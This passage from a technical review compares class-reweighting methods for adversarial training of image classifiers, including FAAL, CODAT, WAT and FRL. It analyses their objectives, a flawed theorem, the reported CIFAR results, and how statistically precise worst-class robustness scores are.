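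| Adaptive weights, Benz and colleagues | Whether class accuracy is above or below the mean | Not stated | Every epoch | Add or subtract 0.05 |
| FRL (Reweight), Xu and colleagues | How far standard and boundary error exceed the average plus $\tau$ | 300 validation images per class | Every round of training | Two multipliers per class, which grow in proportion to the violation |
| WAT, Li and Liu | Accumulated TRADES loss | 300 validation images per class | Every epoch | Exponential, summing to 1 with an extra weight on the average |
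| CFOL, Pethick and colleagues | Accumulated loss on attacked images, corrected for sampling | Training images | Every training step | Sampling probability: exponential, mixed with uniform |

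## How does distributionally robust optimisation choose the weights?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of data distributions that the network might face, rather than from an update rule for the weights like the schemes described so far. The developer looks for the distribution in the set where the network's current loss is highest, and trains the network on it. If the distributions differ only in their class proportions, finding the worst one is the same as choosing class weights.

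### The worst mixture of classes

Let $q_k$ be the share of class $k$ in a mixture, and let $\Delta$ be the set of all mixtures, that is, all non-negative $q$ that sum to 1. With $R_k(\theta)$ again standing for the robust risk of class $k$, the DRO objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\Delta} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k R_k(\theta)$$

The sum is a weighted average of the class risks, so with no limit on the mixture, it is largest when the worst class has all the weight. The objective then becomes $\min_\theta \max_k R_k(\theta)$, as in WAT and CFOL. If the cat class has a risk of 2.0 and the dog class 1.9, the cat class gets all the weight. A few updates on cats alone would make dog the worst class, and all the weight would jump to it. The Hedge and Exp3 updates in WAT and CFOL avoid such jumps.

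Machine-learning researchers call the same idea group DRO when the mixture is over any labelled groups in the data. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each class as a group. It avoids the unlimited version because two earlier papers had found that that version often does not improve on ordinary training.

Hu and colleagues showed in 2018 that DRO can be too pessimistic for classification. In their analysis, the worst distribution can reweight each image separately. If the loss counts errors, that distribution gives all misclassified images the same extra weight, so the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error and the same classifier minimises both. They attributed this to the loss functions used in classification and the very wide range of distributions. This argument doesn't apply to mixtures of classes, which are a narrower set,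 because two classifiers with the same average error can have different class errors.

Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced group DRO for neural networks, found that it needed strong regularisation, meaning extra restrictions that stop the network from fitting the training data completely. Without these, an overparameterised network, one with far more parameters than training images, can fit nearly every training image. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting changes little, even if one group does badly on new data. Adversarial training leaves higher training losses than ordinary training, so the problem is less severe there, but it grows as training continues.

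Zhang, Zhang and colleagues responded by shrinking the set of mixtures. This addresses the pessimism but doesn't help when a network has fitted its training images, because the mixtures are still computed from training losses.

### FAAL: attack, reweight, update

Their method, Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), adds a third optimisation to the usual two:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{w\in\Delta,\; \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},w)\le\tau} \;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big|\,y=k\Big]$$

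$\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ is the largest divergence the weights may have. With $\tau=0$ the weights stay uniform and FAAL is ordinary adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Attack the images with PGD, using the cross-entropy loss.
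2. Compute each class's average margin loss on the attacked images in the batch, and find the weights within the KL limit that make the weighted sum of these averages as large as possible.
3. Multiply each image's cross-entropy loss by $K w_y$, average over the batch, and update the network.

The margin loss of an image is $\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y$, where $z_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. If the network gives an attacked cat image a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", the margin loss is 0.2. The loss lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the network misclassifies the image and negative when it classifies the image correctly.

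Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability and has no upper limit. An image with a true-class probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9, although the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies both. A few extreme images can therefore make a class look much weaker than it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the size of the cross-entropy doesn't show how well the network has learned a class. In the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, they fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with each loss in step 2 and found that the margin loss helped the weakest class more. They show this comparison only in a plot, without numerical values.

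They give no specific reason for keeping cross-entropy in step 3, beyond noting that the steps need not share a loss. A likely reason is that the margin loss is almost flat for an image that the network gets badly wrong, because the probabilities are already near 0 and 1. Its gradient would then do little to correct the network's worst mistakes, while the cross-entropy gradient stays large.

### What the KL limit allows

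The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. The paper and its supplement both put the uniform distribution first, although neither writes out the sum. In the standard definition, which Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, also use, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{w_k}$$

Van Parys and colleagues point out that most earlier work on DRO with this divergence put the reference distribution second. The two orders give different weights. FAAL finds its weights with a numerical solver, but the form of the solution follows from a Lagrange multiplier argument. Write $\ell_k$ for the class losses. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives

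$$w_k = \frac{1/(\mu-\ell_k)}{\sum_j 1/(\mu-\ell_j)}$$

where $\mu$ is a number larger than every class loss, chosen so that the divergence equals $\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, $\mu$ moves down towards the largest loss, and the weight of the worst class grows towards 1. No weight ever reaches zero, because $\log(1/w_k)$ would then be infinite. With the uniform distribution second, the solution is $w_k \propto e^{\ell_k/\lambda}$ for some $\lambda>0$, the exponential form that Hedge also produces, and the worst class takes all the weight once $\tau$ reaches $\log K$.

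Suppose that the attacked images of three classes have average margin losses of 0.3 for the cat, 0 for the dog and −0.3 for the car. These are the resulting weights:

| $\tau$ | Cat, dog, car with uniform first (FAAL) | Cat, dog, car with uniform second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.476, 0.302, 0.221 | 0.470, 0.317, 0.213 |
| 0.25 | 0.664, 0.211, 0.125 | 0.654, 0.250, 0.096 |
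| 0.5 | 0.786, 0.138, 0.076 | 0.797, 0.168, 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.905, 0.063, 0.032 | 0.980, 0.019, less than 0.001 |

The order hardly matters for small $\tau$. At $\tau=1$, the car class gets almost no weight in the right-hand column, while FAAL gives it about 3%.

The effect of a given $\tau$ also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes and $\tau=0.5$, the setting for CIFAR-10, one class can have at most about 57% of the weight. With 100 classes and $\tau=0.05$, the setting for CIFAR-100, one class can have at most about 8%.

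The weights depend only on the relative spacing of the losses. Margin losses of 0.003, 0 and −0.003 would give the same weights as the losses in the example, because multiplying all losses by the same positive number does not change which mixture is worst. So FAAL has no equivalent of FRL's tolerance, within which a lagging class gains no extra weight. Unless the class losses are exactly equal, the solver moves the weights as far from uniform as $\tau$ permits.

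That makes noise important, because a batch of 128 images, the size used for training from scratch, contains only about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class. If the margins within a class have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 13 images is typically off by 0.14, which is large compared with many of the differences between classes. In CIFAR-100, more than a quarter of the classes are missing from a typical batch, and most of the rest have one or two images. (FAAL sets the margin of a missing class to −1, the best possible value.) The supplement shows that the weights vary a lot from batch to batch, although their average over training does favour the weak classes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues see this variation as an advantage, because class bias may shift too quickly for weights updated once per epoch to follow. The variation could equally be sampling noise that averages out over many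 updates, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### FAAL's settings and ablations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues mainly use FAAL to repair adversarially trained networks. They took a wide residual network (WRN-34-10) trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two epochs with $\tau=0.5$. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.4% to 35.7%, and average robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning for four, six or eight epochs gave worst-class accuracies between 34.0% and 35.8%, with no trend, so the whole gain comes in the first two epochs. Such a short run leaves the network little time to fit the reweighted training images, which may help FAAL avoid the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found.

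To train from scratch, they ran 100 epochs of adversarial training with uniform weights, then switched on the class weights with $\tau=0.25$ and raised $\tau$ to 0.5 after epoch 150. From epoch 100 they also averaged the network's parameters over time, which makes the results more stable. Solving for the weights in every batch adds little time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 2.69 minutes, compared with 2.63 for TRADES.

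They varied several other parts of the method:

- **The limit $\tau$.** They fine-tuned a TRADES network with values from 0 to 1. Worst-class accuracy rose with $\tau$ and average accuracy fell. They chose 0.5 as a compromise, without stating whether the accuracies came from held-out training images or from the test set.
- **The training loss.** On a PGD-trained PreAct-ResNet18, replacing PGD with TRADES during fine-tuning left worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack about the same (30.7% against 31.1%). Accuracy on clean images fell to 78.0%, compared with 82.3% for the PGD version, which they made the default.
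- **A stronger adversary.** FRL improves weak classes partly by enlarging the perturbation radius. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The wide network then reached 36.9% in its worst class and kept its original average of 52.5%. AWP raises average robustness even without class weights, so the recovered average is no evidence that the weights themselves became cheaper.

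FAAL lowered average robust accuracy more for the network that started out most robust. That network had been trained with both TRADES and AWP, and had an average robust accuracy of 56.2% and a worst-class accuracy of 25.8%. FAAL without AWP raised worst-class accuracy to 30.6% but lowered the average to 49.9%. FAAL with AWP raised worst-class accuracy to 37.0% and lowered the average to 53.9%.

### What Theorem 1 of FAAL covers

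Zhang, Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}}$ be the weighted margin loss under the worst permitted weights, and let $\mathcal{L}=\frac1K\sum_k \ell_k$ be the plain average of the class losses on a test distribution whose class proportions may have shifted. For $n$ observed samples,

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}} > \mathcal{L}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\tau n + O(n)}$$

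They conclude that test performance will, with high probability, be at least as good as the estimate from training.

As printed, the bound is vacuous because $O(n)$ stands for an unspecified term that may grow as fast as $n$. If that term is $\tau n$ or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative. This is probably a copying error. The supplement cites Van Parys and colleagues for the underlying lemma, and their version has $o(T)$, a term that becomes negligible relative to the sample size $T$. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proves a similar bound with $O(1)$.

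Correcting the exponent does not fix the argument. If both sides use the same class losses, the inequality always holds, so no probability is needed. The uniform weights are always within the KL limit, so the maximum weighted loss over all permitted weights is at least the uniform average. The two are equal when $\tau=0$ or all class losses are the same. To be useful to a developer, the theorem would have to cover a difference between training and test data.

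The lemma does cover one such difference, sampling error. If we draw $n$ independent samples from an unknown distribution, then with high probability that distribution lies within a KL ball around the observed frequencies. Van Parys and colleagues proved that the worst-case expected cost over this ball, with the observed frequencies as the first argument of the KL divergence, is the least cautious estimate of the expected cost whose chance of being too low shrinks at the chosen exponential rate. The order of the arguments matters because an outcome can be possible and still be missing from the sample, and only this order lets the ball include distributions that give it positive probability.

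FAAL's proof replaces the recorded class frequencies with the uniform distribution. But CIFAR-10's training and test sets each hold equally many images of every class, so the class proportions are not estimated from a random sample and do not shift between the two sets. The images within each class do differ, yet every mixture that FAAL considers is built from the same training losses. Bennouna and colleagues define their ball over the distribution of images, so it can include images that never appeared in training, and their objective has an extra term for the worst possible input. Their guarantee for the average test loss doesn't carry over to a ball over ten class weights.

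Even if the inequality held on test data, it would bound the average margin loss across classes, not the loss of the worst class. In the three-class example with $\tau=0.5$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}}$ is 0.213. Suppose that on test images the cat's margin loss is 0.9, while the dog and the car stay at 0 and −0.3. The average is 0.2, so the inequality holds even though the network is wrong about nearly every attacked cat.

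Experiments with shifted images test more directly whether FAAL protects against unknown shifts. The supplement reports results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as noise and blur. Compared with plain TRADES, FAAL with the TRADES loss raised worst-class accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three kinds of noise and made almost no difference on brightness changes and snow. It lowered worst-class accuracy by 5 points on zoom blur and 8 points on motion blur, though it still beat two other reweighting methods on both. The class proportions are equal in all of these tests, so the results show that weights learned under attack help with some changes to the images and hurt with others.

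### CODAT: a penalty on unequal class losses

Zhi and colleagues call their method Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT). It has the same structure as FAAL but measures the distance from uniform with the $\chi^2$-divergence:

$$\max_{w\in\Delta} \sum_k w_k R_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(w_k-1/K)^2}{1/K} \le \eta$$

This $\eta$ is a limit on the weights, like $\tau$, and not the speed of the weight updates that the same letter denotes in WAT. The benefit of the $\chi^2$-divergence is a formula for the solution, so no solver is needed. Let $\bar R$ be the mean of the class risks and $V$ their variance across classes. The weights derived in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* are

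$$w_k = \frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{V}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right)$$

A class at the mean has weight $1/K$, and other classes gain or lose weight in proportion to how many standard deviations they are above or below the mean. Inserting these weights into the objective gives

$$\min_\theta\; \bar R + \sqrt{\eta V}$$

CODAT therefore changes only the objective of adversarial training, which becomes the average class risk plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the risk across classes. For each batch, the algorithm computes each class's average cross-entropy on the attacked images, combines these averages into this objective, and takes a gradient step.

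FAAL's objective is close to CODAT's when $\tau$ is small. Van Parys and colleagues show that a small KL limit adds an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the costs, and expanding the logarithm gives $\eta=2\tau$ for a limit of $\tau$. In the example, FAAL with $\tau=0.05$ and CODAT with $\eta=0.1$ both have an objective of about 0.077. The choice of divergence matters only when the weights move further from uniform.

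The formula can give negative weights at larger values of $\eta$, because Zhi and colleagues require nonnegative weights but leave this condition out when they solve for the optimum. With the three example losses as class risks, $\eta=0.3$ gives weights of 0.557, 0.333 and 0.110, which is correct. With $\eta=0.8$ the formula gives 0.699, 0.333 and −0.032, while the true worst mixture has weights of 0.724, 0.276 and 0. A class gets a negative weight whenever its risk is more than $1/\sqrt\eta$ standard deviations below the mean. This threshold is 1.83 for $\eta=0.3$ and 1.12 for $\eta=0.8$. The rule of Benz and colleagues also allows negative weights. Zhi and colleagues use $\eta=0.3$ for ResNet-18 and $\eta=0.8$ for WRN-34-10. Among ten classes, the strongest class's risk is often more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean, so WRN-34-10 probably trained with some negative weights.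 When weights are negative, the objective is still an upper bound on the true worst case but no longer equals it.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proves this formula for given class risks. It proves no bound on test data, for the average or for any single class. CODAT takes the same step as an algorithm that first computes the weights and then updates the network, because the gradient of $\bar R+\sqrt{\eta V}$ is exactly the gradient of the weighted loss with the formula's weights held fixed. The paper claims that CODAT optimises weights and network jointly, whereas other methods compute the weights in a separate step that may conflict with training the network, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. CODAT does differ from FAAL in that it uses one loss both to choose the weights and to train the network, while FAAL chooses its weights by margin and trains on cross-entropy.

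The contrast with WAT is larger:

| | WAT | FAAL | CODAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted mixtures | All | $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},w)\le\tau$ | $\chi^2$-divergence from uniform at most $\eta$ |
| Signal | TRADES loss on validation images, added up over epochs | Margin loss in the current batch | Cross-entropy in the current batch |
| How the weights are found | Hedge, once per epoch | Numerical solver, every batch | Formula, every batch |
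| Largest possible weight of one class in ten | Approaches 1 over time | 0.57 at $\tau=0.5$ | 0.26 at $\eta=0.3$, 0.37 at $\eta=0.8$ |

Zhi and colleagues describe the Hedge weights as heuristic, but Hedge has a guarantee on average losses over many epochs. FAAL and CODAT instead find the worst mixture for the current batch, without using earlier batches.

### CODAT's results and its fairness measure

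Zhi and colleagues compared CODAT with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and four reweighting or rebalancing methods. They did not compare it with FAAL, which they name as one of the two methods closest to CODAT. The table gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for three of the methods.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | WAT | CODAT | Fairness elasticity of CODAT |
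|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.0 / 18.8 | 46.8 / 30.9 | 46.6 / 32.3 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 47.5 / 22.3 | 50.1 / 30.3 | 50.2 / 33.4 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.2 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 1.0 | 22.9 / 2.0 | 2.81 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.3 / 31.9 | 47.0 / 33.3 | 46.3 / 38.6 | 1.20 |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 33.9 / 5.8 | 29.7 / 11.6 | 29.5 / 13.3 | 3.24 |

CODAT has the highest worst-class accuracy in every row, tied with CFOL on CIFAR-100. Its lead over WAT on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is 1.4 points, or 14 test images, and could be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The five-point lead on SVHN is more convincing. With ResNet-18, CODAT averages 80.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about three points below ordinary adversarial training.

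The last column is the paper's own measure, the fairness elasticity coefficient. It compares a method with a baseline, here ordinary adversarial training:

$$\text{FEC} = \exp\left(\frac{A_{\text{wc}}-A_{\text{wc}}^{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{wc}}^{\text{base}}} - \frac{\bar A^{\text{base}}-\bar A}{\bar A^{\text{base}}}\right)$$

$A_{\text{wc}}$ is worst-class accuracy and $\bar A$ is average accuracy. A value above 1 means the worst class gained more, relative to its starting point, than the average lost. Because the changes are relative, a low starting point inflates the result. The coefficient is 2.81 on CIFAR-100, where the worst class went from 1 to 2 correct images out of 100, but 2.03 on CIFAR-10, where the worst class gained 13.5 points. The coefficient can rank methods that share a dataset and a baseline, but the plain accuracies are easier to interpret.

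To choose $\eta$, Zhi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with twenty values from 0.1 to 2.0. As $\eta$ increased, worst-class accuracy rose and then fell, while average accuracy fell throughout. They attribute the decline in worst-class accuracy to the network becoming too conservative. Negative weights on the strong classes may contribute, since they become more common as $\eta$ grows. The paper mentions no validation set for this choice. If Zhi and colleagues compared the twenty networks on test images, the reported worst-class accuracy for the chosen value is somewhat too high.

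## How much does reweighting help the least robust class, and at what cost?

On CIFAR-10, the better reweighting schemes raise worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points over TRADES. Average robust accuracy usually falls by less than three points, and in some comparisons it doesn't fall at all. On CIFAR-100, the gain amounts to one or two more test images classified correctly in the worst class. These figures come from a handful of experiments, and worst-class accuracy has a large margin of error. They are good evidence that reweighting helps on CIFAR-10, but much weaker evidence about which scheme is best.

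### Training from scratch

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several of the schemes in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, as baselines for their own method, which uses no class weights. The table shows results for PreAct-ResNet-18 networks after 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives average and worst-class accuracy in per cent.

| Method | AutoAttack | Clean images |
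|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.38 / 12.9 | 82.72 / 55.8 |
| TRADES | 49.05 / 20.7 | 82.54 / 66.1 |
| WAT | 46.16 / 30.7 | 80.37 / 66.0 |
| FAAL with the PGD loss | 49.10 / 33.7 | 82.20 / 62.9 |
| FAAL with the TRADES loss | 48.48 / 33.6 | 81.62 / 68.9 |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. FAAL with the PGD loss is 20.8 points more robust than PGD training in the worst class. But TRADES, which uses no class weights, already beats PGD training by 7.8 points in the worst class and 1.7 points on average, so it is the better baseline for deciding whether to add weights. Compared with TRADES, FAAL gains 13.0 points in the worst class with the same average, while WAT gains 10.0 points and lowers the average by 2.9.

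FAAL's average accuracy is also 1.7 points higher than PGD training's. Class weights are unlikely to explain this gain, because they shift training away from the strong classes. A likelier cause is that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the network's parameters over the second half of their FAAL runs. CFA, which adjusts the attack radius and other training settings for each class, also averages parameters and has the highest average accuracy in the comparison, 50.1%. When combined with TRADES, CFA reaches 26.5% on its worst class. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues mention no averaging for PGD training, TRADES or WAT, so part of FAAL's three-point lead over WAT in average accuracy may come from parameter averaging rather than from how the two methods choose their weights.

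The table's figures for FAAL match, to the last digit, those Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published a year earlier, and the two papers share a co-author. Both papers almost certainly report the same training runs, so the table is not an independent check on FAAL. WAT has better support, because its gain and its downside in the table are close to those in Li and Liu's own experiments with a ResNet-18.

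### Repairing a trained network

FRL and FAAL can both start from a network that is already robust and strengthen its weak classes. The next table gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack for a wide residual network (WRN-34-10) on CIFAR-10, before and after this repair. FRL here combines class weights with a larger perturbation radius for weak classes, at a tolerance of 5%. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, and TRADES-AWP adds adversarial weight perturbation to TRADES.

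| Starting network | Before | FRL, 80 epochs | FAAL, 2 epochs | FAAL with AWP, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.46 / 24.4 | 46.97 / 33.1 | 50.81 / 35.7 | 52.47 / 36.9 |
| TRADES | 52.51 / 23.2 | 49.97 / 35.4 | 50.91 / 35.3 | 52.45 / 35.4 |
| MART | 50.95 / 22.0 | 49.19 / 31.7 | 48.63 / 34.0 | 50.31 / 36.4 |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.18 / 25.8 | 46.50 / 27.7 | 49.87 / 30.6 | 53.93 / 37.0 |

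All three repairs start from a model trained with plain TRADES and raise the worst class's robust accuracy by about 12 points. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points with FRL, by 1.6 with FAAL, and by less than 0.1 with FAAL and AWP together. Jin and colleagues measured 664 seconds per epoch for TRADES on this network, so 80 epochs at that speed take almost 15 hours. Two epochs of FAAL with AWP, at 921 seconds each, take about half an hour.

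FRL did badly on the TRADES-AWP network, the most robust of the four. Robust accuracy rose 1.9 points for the worst class but fell 9.7 points on average. The gap between the two shrank from 30.4 points to 18.8, and more than four fifths of that came from the falling average. The worst class's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 67.9% to 65.9%. Raising the tolerance to 7% changed little (46.53% average, 28.6% worst class).

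Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that FRL builds on TRADES, which helps it when the starting network was also trained with TRADES. That doesn't explain why FRL fails on a network trained with both TRADES and AWP. The reason may be that FRL ran for 80 epochs without AWP. Repairing a network without the weight perturbation seems to lose much of what the perturbation had achieved, since FAAL kept more of this network's average accuracy with AWP than without it.

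A small fall in average robustness can come with larger losses in individual classes. When FRL was applied to the TRADES network, the average fell by 2.54 points, or 25.4 points summed over the ten classes. The weakest class gained at least 12.2 points, so the other nine lost at least 37.6 points in total, or about 4 each. Jin and colleagues also report that the robustness of the best class went from 77.1% to 75.7%. The class that is now strongest can therefore have lost at most 1.4 points, so the remaining eight lost at least 4.5 points each on average. The strongest class is still more than twice as robust as the weakest.

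Extra training data can improve robustness on the worst class about as much as reweighting does. Jin and colleagues list two wide networks that Pang and colleagues trained in 2022 on CIFAR-10 plus a million artificially generated images, without class weights. Under AutoAttack, the smaller network has 33.8% accuracy on its worst class and 61.0% on average, and the larger one has 35.1% and 63.3%. The worst-class scores are about the same as those of the reweighted networks, but the averages are about 10 points higher. The worst class is still 27 to 28 points below the average.

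### Rho, a single number for gain and loss

Because each scheme trades some average accuracy for worst-class accuracy, Li and Liu proposed a measure that combines the two. It is the relative gain of the worst class minus the relative loss of the average, which is also the exponent in CODAT's fairness elasticity coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{wc}}-A_{\text{wc}}^{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{wc}}^{\text{base}}} - \frac{\bar A^{\text{base}}-\bar A}{\bar A^{\text{base}}}$$

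The baseline is the same training method without the fairness scheme. With TRADES as the baseline, two rows of the first table give

$$\rho_{\text{WAT}} = \frac{30.70-20.70}{20.70} - \frac{49.05-46.16}{49.05} = 0.483 - 0.059 = 0.42$$

$$\rho_{\text{FAAL}} = \frac{33.70-20.70}{20.70} - \frac{49.05-49.10}{49.05} = 0.628 + 0.001 = 0.63$$

FRL scores 0.48 on the TRADES network in the second table and −0.10 on the TRADES-AWP network, where the relative loss was larger than the gain.

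Li and Liu computed $\rho$ for their own comparison of five methods, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with AutoAttack:

| Method | ResNet-18, average / worst | $\rho$ | WRN-34-10, average / worst | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.64 / 21.7 | 0 | 51.22 / 20.9 | 0 |
| FRL, weights only | 46.08 / 25.4 | 0.118 | 48.36 / 27.1 | 0.241 |
| FRL, weights and larger radii | 45.94 / 26.1 | 0.147 | 48.98 / 28.6 | 0.325 |
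| Add-or-subtract rule of Benz and colleagues | 40.32 / 29.2 | 0.175 | 43.10 / 29.4 | 0.248 |
| WAT | 46.04 / 30.1 | 0.334 | 49.12 / 30.7 | 0.428 |

The two FRL rows show that class weights alone account for most of FRL's gain, 3.7 of 4.4 points on the smaller network and 6.2 of 7.7 on the larger. The rule of Benz and colleagues comes within about a point of WAT in the worst class, but its average is about six points lower. The rule does best at making accuracy even across classes. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which targets the margin between classes, it cut the standard deviation of class accuracies from 16 points to 5, while WAT cut it only to 12. Li and Liu cite this result to argue against variance as a measure, because the rule's average was nine points below that of TRADES.

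Like that coefficient, $\rho$ depends heavily on the baseline. Switching the baseline from TRADES to PGD training raises WAT's score from 0.42 to 1.35 and FAAL's from 0.63 to 1.65, although the networks are the same. One point in the worst class raises $\rho$ as much as 2.4 points in the average when the baseline is TRADES, and as much as 3.7 points when it is PGD training. Neither rate is based on the needs of a particular application.

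The same method can also score very differently in two papers. Li and Liu report a worst class of 28.6% for FRL with both weights and larger radii on WRN-34-10. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, FRL with the same tolerance brought a TRADES network of the same architecture to 35.4%. This gap of nearly seven points is larger than most gaps between methods within either paper.

### How precise is a worst-class score?

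The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. If a network's true robust accuracy on a class is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.35$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is 1.5 points, so a reported 35% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 32% to 38%. The average over all 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, so a three-point change in the average is much stronger evidence of a real change than a three-point change in the worst class.

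FAAL's 3.0-point lead over WAT in the first table amounts to 30 of 1,000 images. If the two scores came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be 2.1 points, and two equally good methods could easily differ by this much. When both networks have the same weakest class, they are tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. For example, if exactly one of the networks were correct on 150 of the 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. A three-point lead would then be fairly convincing, but a one-point lead could easily be chance. Neither paper reports how many images only one network classifies correctly.

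Sampling error covers only the choice of test images. Retraining with a different random seed also gives a different network, and Pethick and colleagues found that CFOL's worst-class accuracy varied by about five points between runs. The comparison tables here show only one run per method.

On CIFAR-100, the worst class of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack scored 1% with TRADES, 2% with FRL, and 3% with WAT and FAAL. Each class has 100 test images, so the best schemes gained two images over TRADES. The measure $\rho$ makes this gain look large. WAT's $\rho$ is 1.97, nearly five times its value in the same paper's CIFAR-10 comparison. In Li and Liu's experiments, FRL with weights only raised the worst class from 1% to 2% under the CW attack, and this one-image gain produced a $\rho$ of 0.900 even though the average fell by 2.5 points.

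Worst-class accuracy is the smallest of several noisy measurements, so on average it is lower than the true accuracy of the weakest class. If a network had a true robust accuracy of 35% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest measured score would average about 32.7% because of chance alone. With 100 classes of 100 images each and a true accuracy of 25% on every class, the lowest score would average about 14%, so the network would look very unequal even though it treats all classes equally well.

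This bias almost disappears when the cat class is far below all the others, because the minimum is then nearly always the cat class's score. But reweighting brings several weak classes close together. If three of them have a true accuracy of 35%, the lowest measured score is about 1.3 points below that on average. Worst-class accuracy therefore slightly understates what reweighting achieves. A developer can reduce the bias by identifying the weakest class on validation images and then reporting that class's test accuracy.

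Both comparison papers report "the best results", but neither explains which images were used to choose the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training), or whether the average and worst-class figures in a row come from the same checkpoint. If the researchers chose by test accuracy, the reported scores are too high, and the error grows with the number of checkpoints. For independent measurements with a standard error of 1.5 points, picking the best of 80 adds about 3.6 points on average, and picking the better of two adds about 0.8. Real checkpoints are not independent, so the true figures are smaller. Still, FRL had 80 epochs to choose from and FAAL had two, so this selection would have favoured FRL, and FAAL's advantage may be larger than it looks.

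### What PGD alone hides

PGD fails on some images because the gradient it follows is small or points the wrong way, and the other attacks in AutoAttack break some of these. If the difference between the two attacks were the same for every network, PGD would still rank methods correctly. The results of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that it isn't:

| WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Worst class, PGD with 20 steps | Worst class, AutoAttack |
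|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 29.9 | 24.4 |
| TRADES | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| MART | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| TRADES, then FRL | 40.6 | 35.4 |
| TRADES, then FAAL with AWP | 43.3 | 35.4 |
| MART, then FAAL | 37.8 | 34.0 |

Of the three unrepaired networks, MART has the highest worst-class robustness under PGD but the lowest under AutoAttack. The ranking by average robustness also reverses, with MART first at 56.2% under PGD and last at 51.0% under AutoAttack.

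PGD can overstate or understate the gain from reweighting. For the TRADES network, FAAL with AWP gains 16.2 points under PGD but only 12.2 under AutoAttack. It also leads FRL by 2.7 points under PGD, but the two are equal under AutoAttack. For the MART network, FAAL gains 5.3 points under PGD and 12.0 under AutoAttack, because PGD greatly overstated the robustness of the unrepaired network's worst class.

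PGD can overstate a method's lead even with many steps. With 100-step PGD on a ResNet-18, Li and Liu found that WAT's worst-class accuracy was 2.8 points higher than that of the rule from Benz and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, it was 0.9 points higher, a difference of nine images.

### Auditing existing networks with GF-Score

AutoAttack is slow, and a user who downloads a robust network usually gets only its average accuracy. GF-Score, from Shah and colleagues, estimates how robust each class is without running any attack. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ it computes

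$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} p_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is zero if the network misclassifies the image and grows with the margin of the correct class. It is a lower bound on the Euclidean length of the perturbation that an attacker needs. Averaging $g$ over the images of one class gives that class's score. The images come from a generative model, so the guarantee covers real pictures only as far as the generated ones resemble them.

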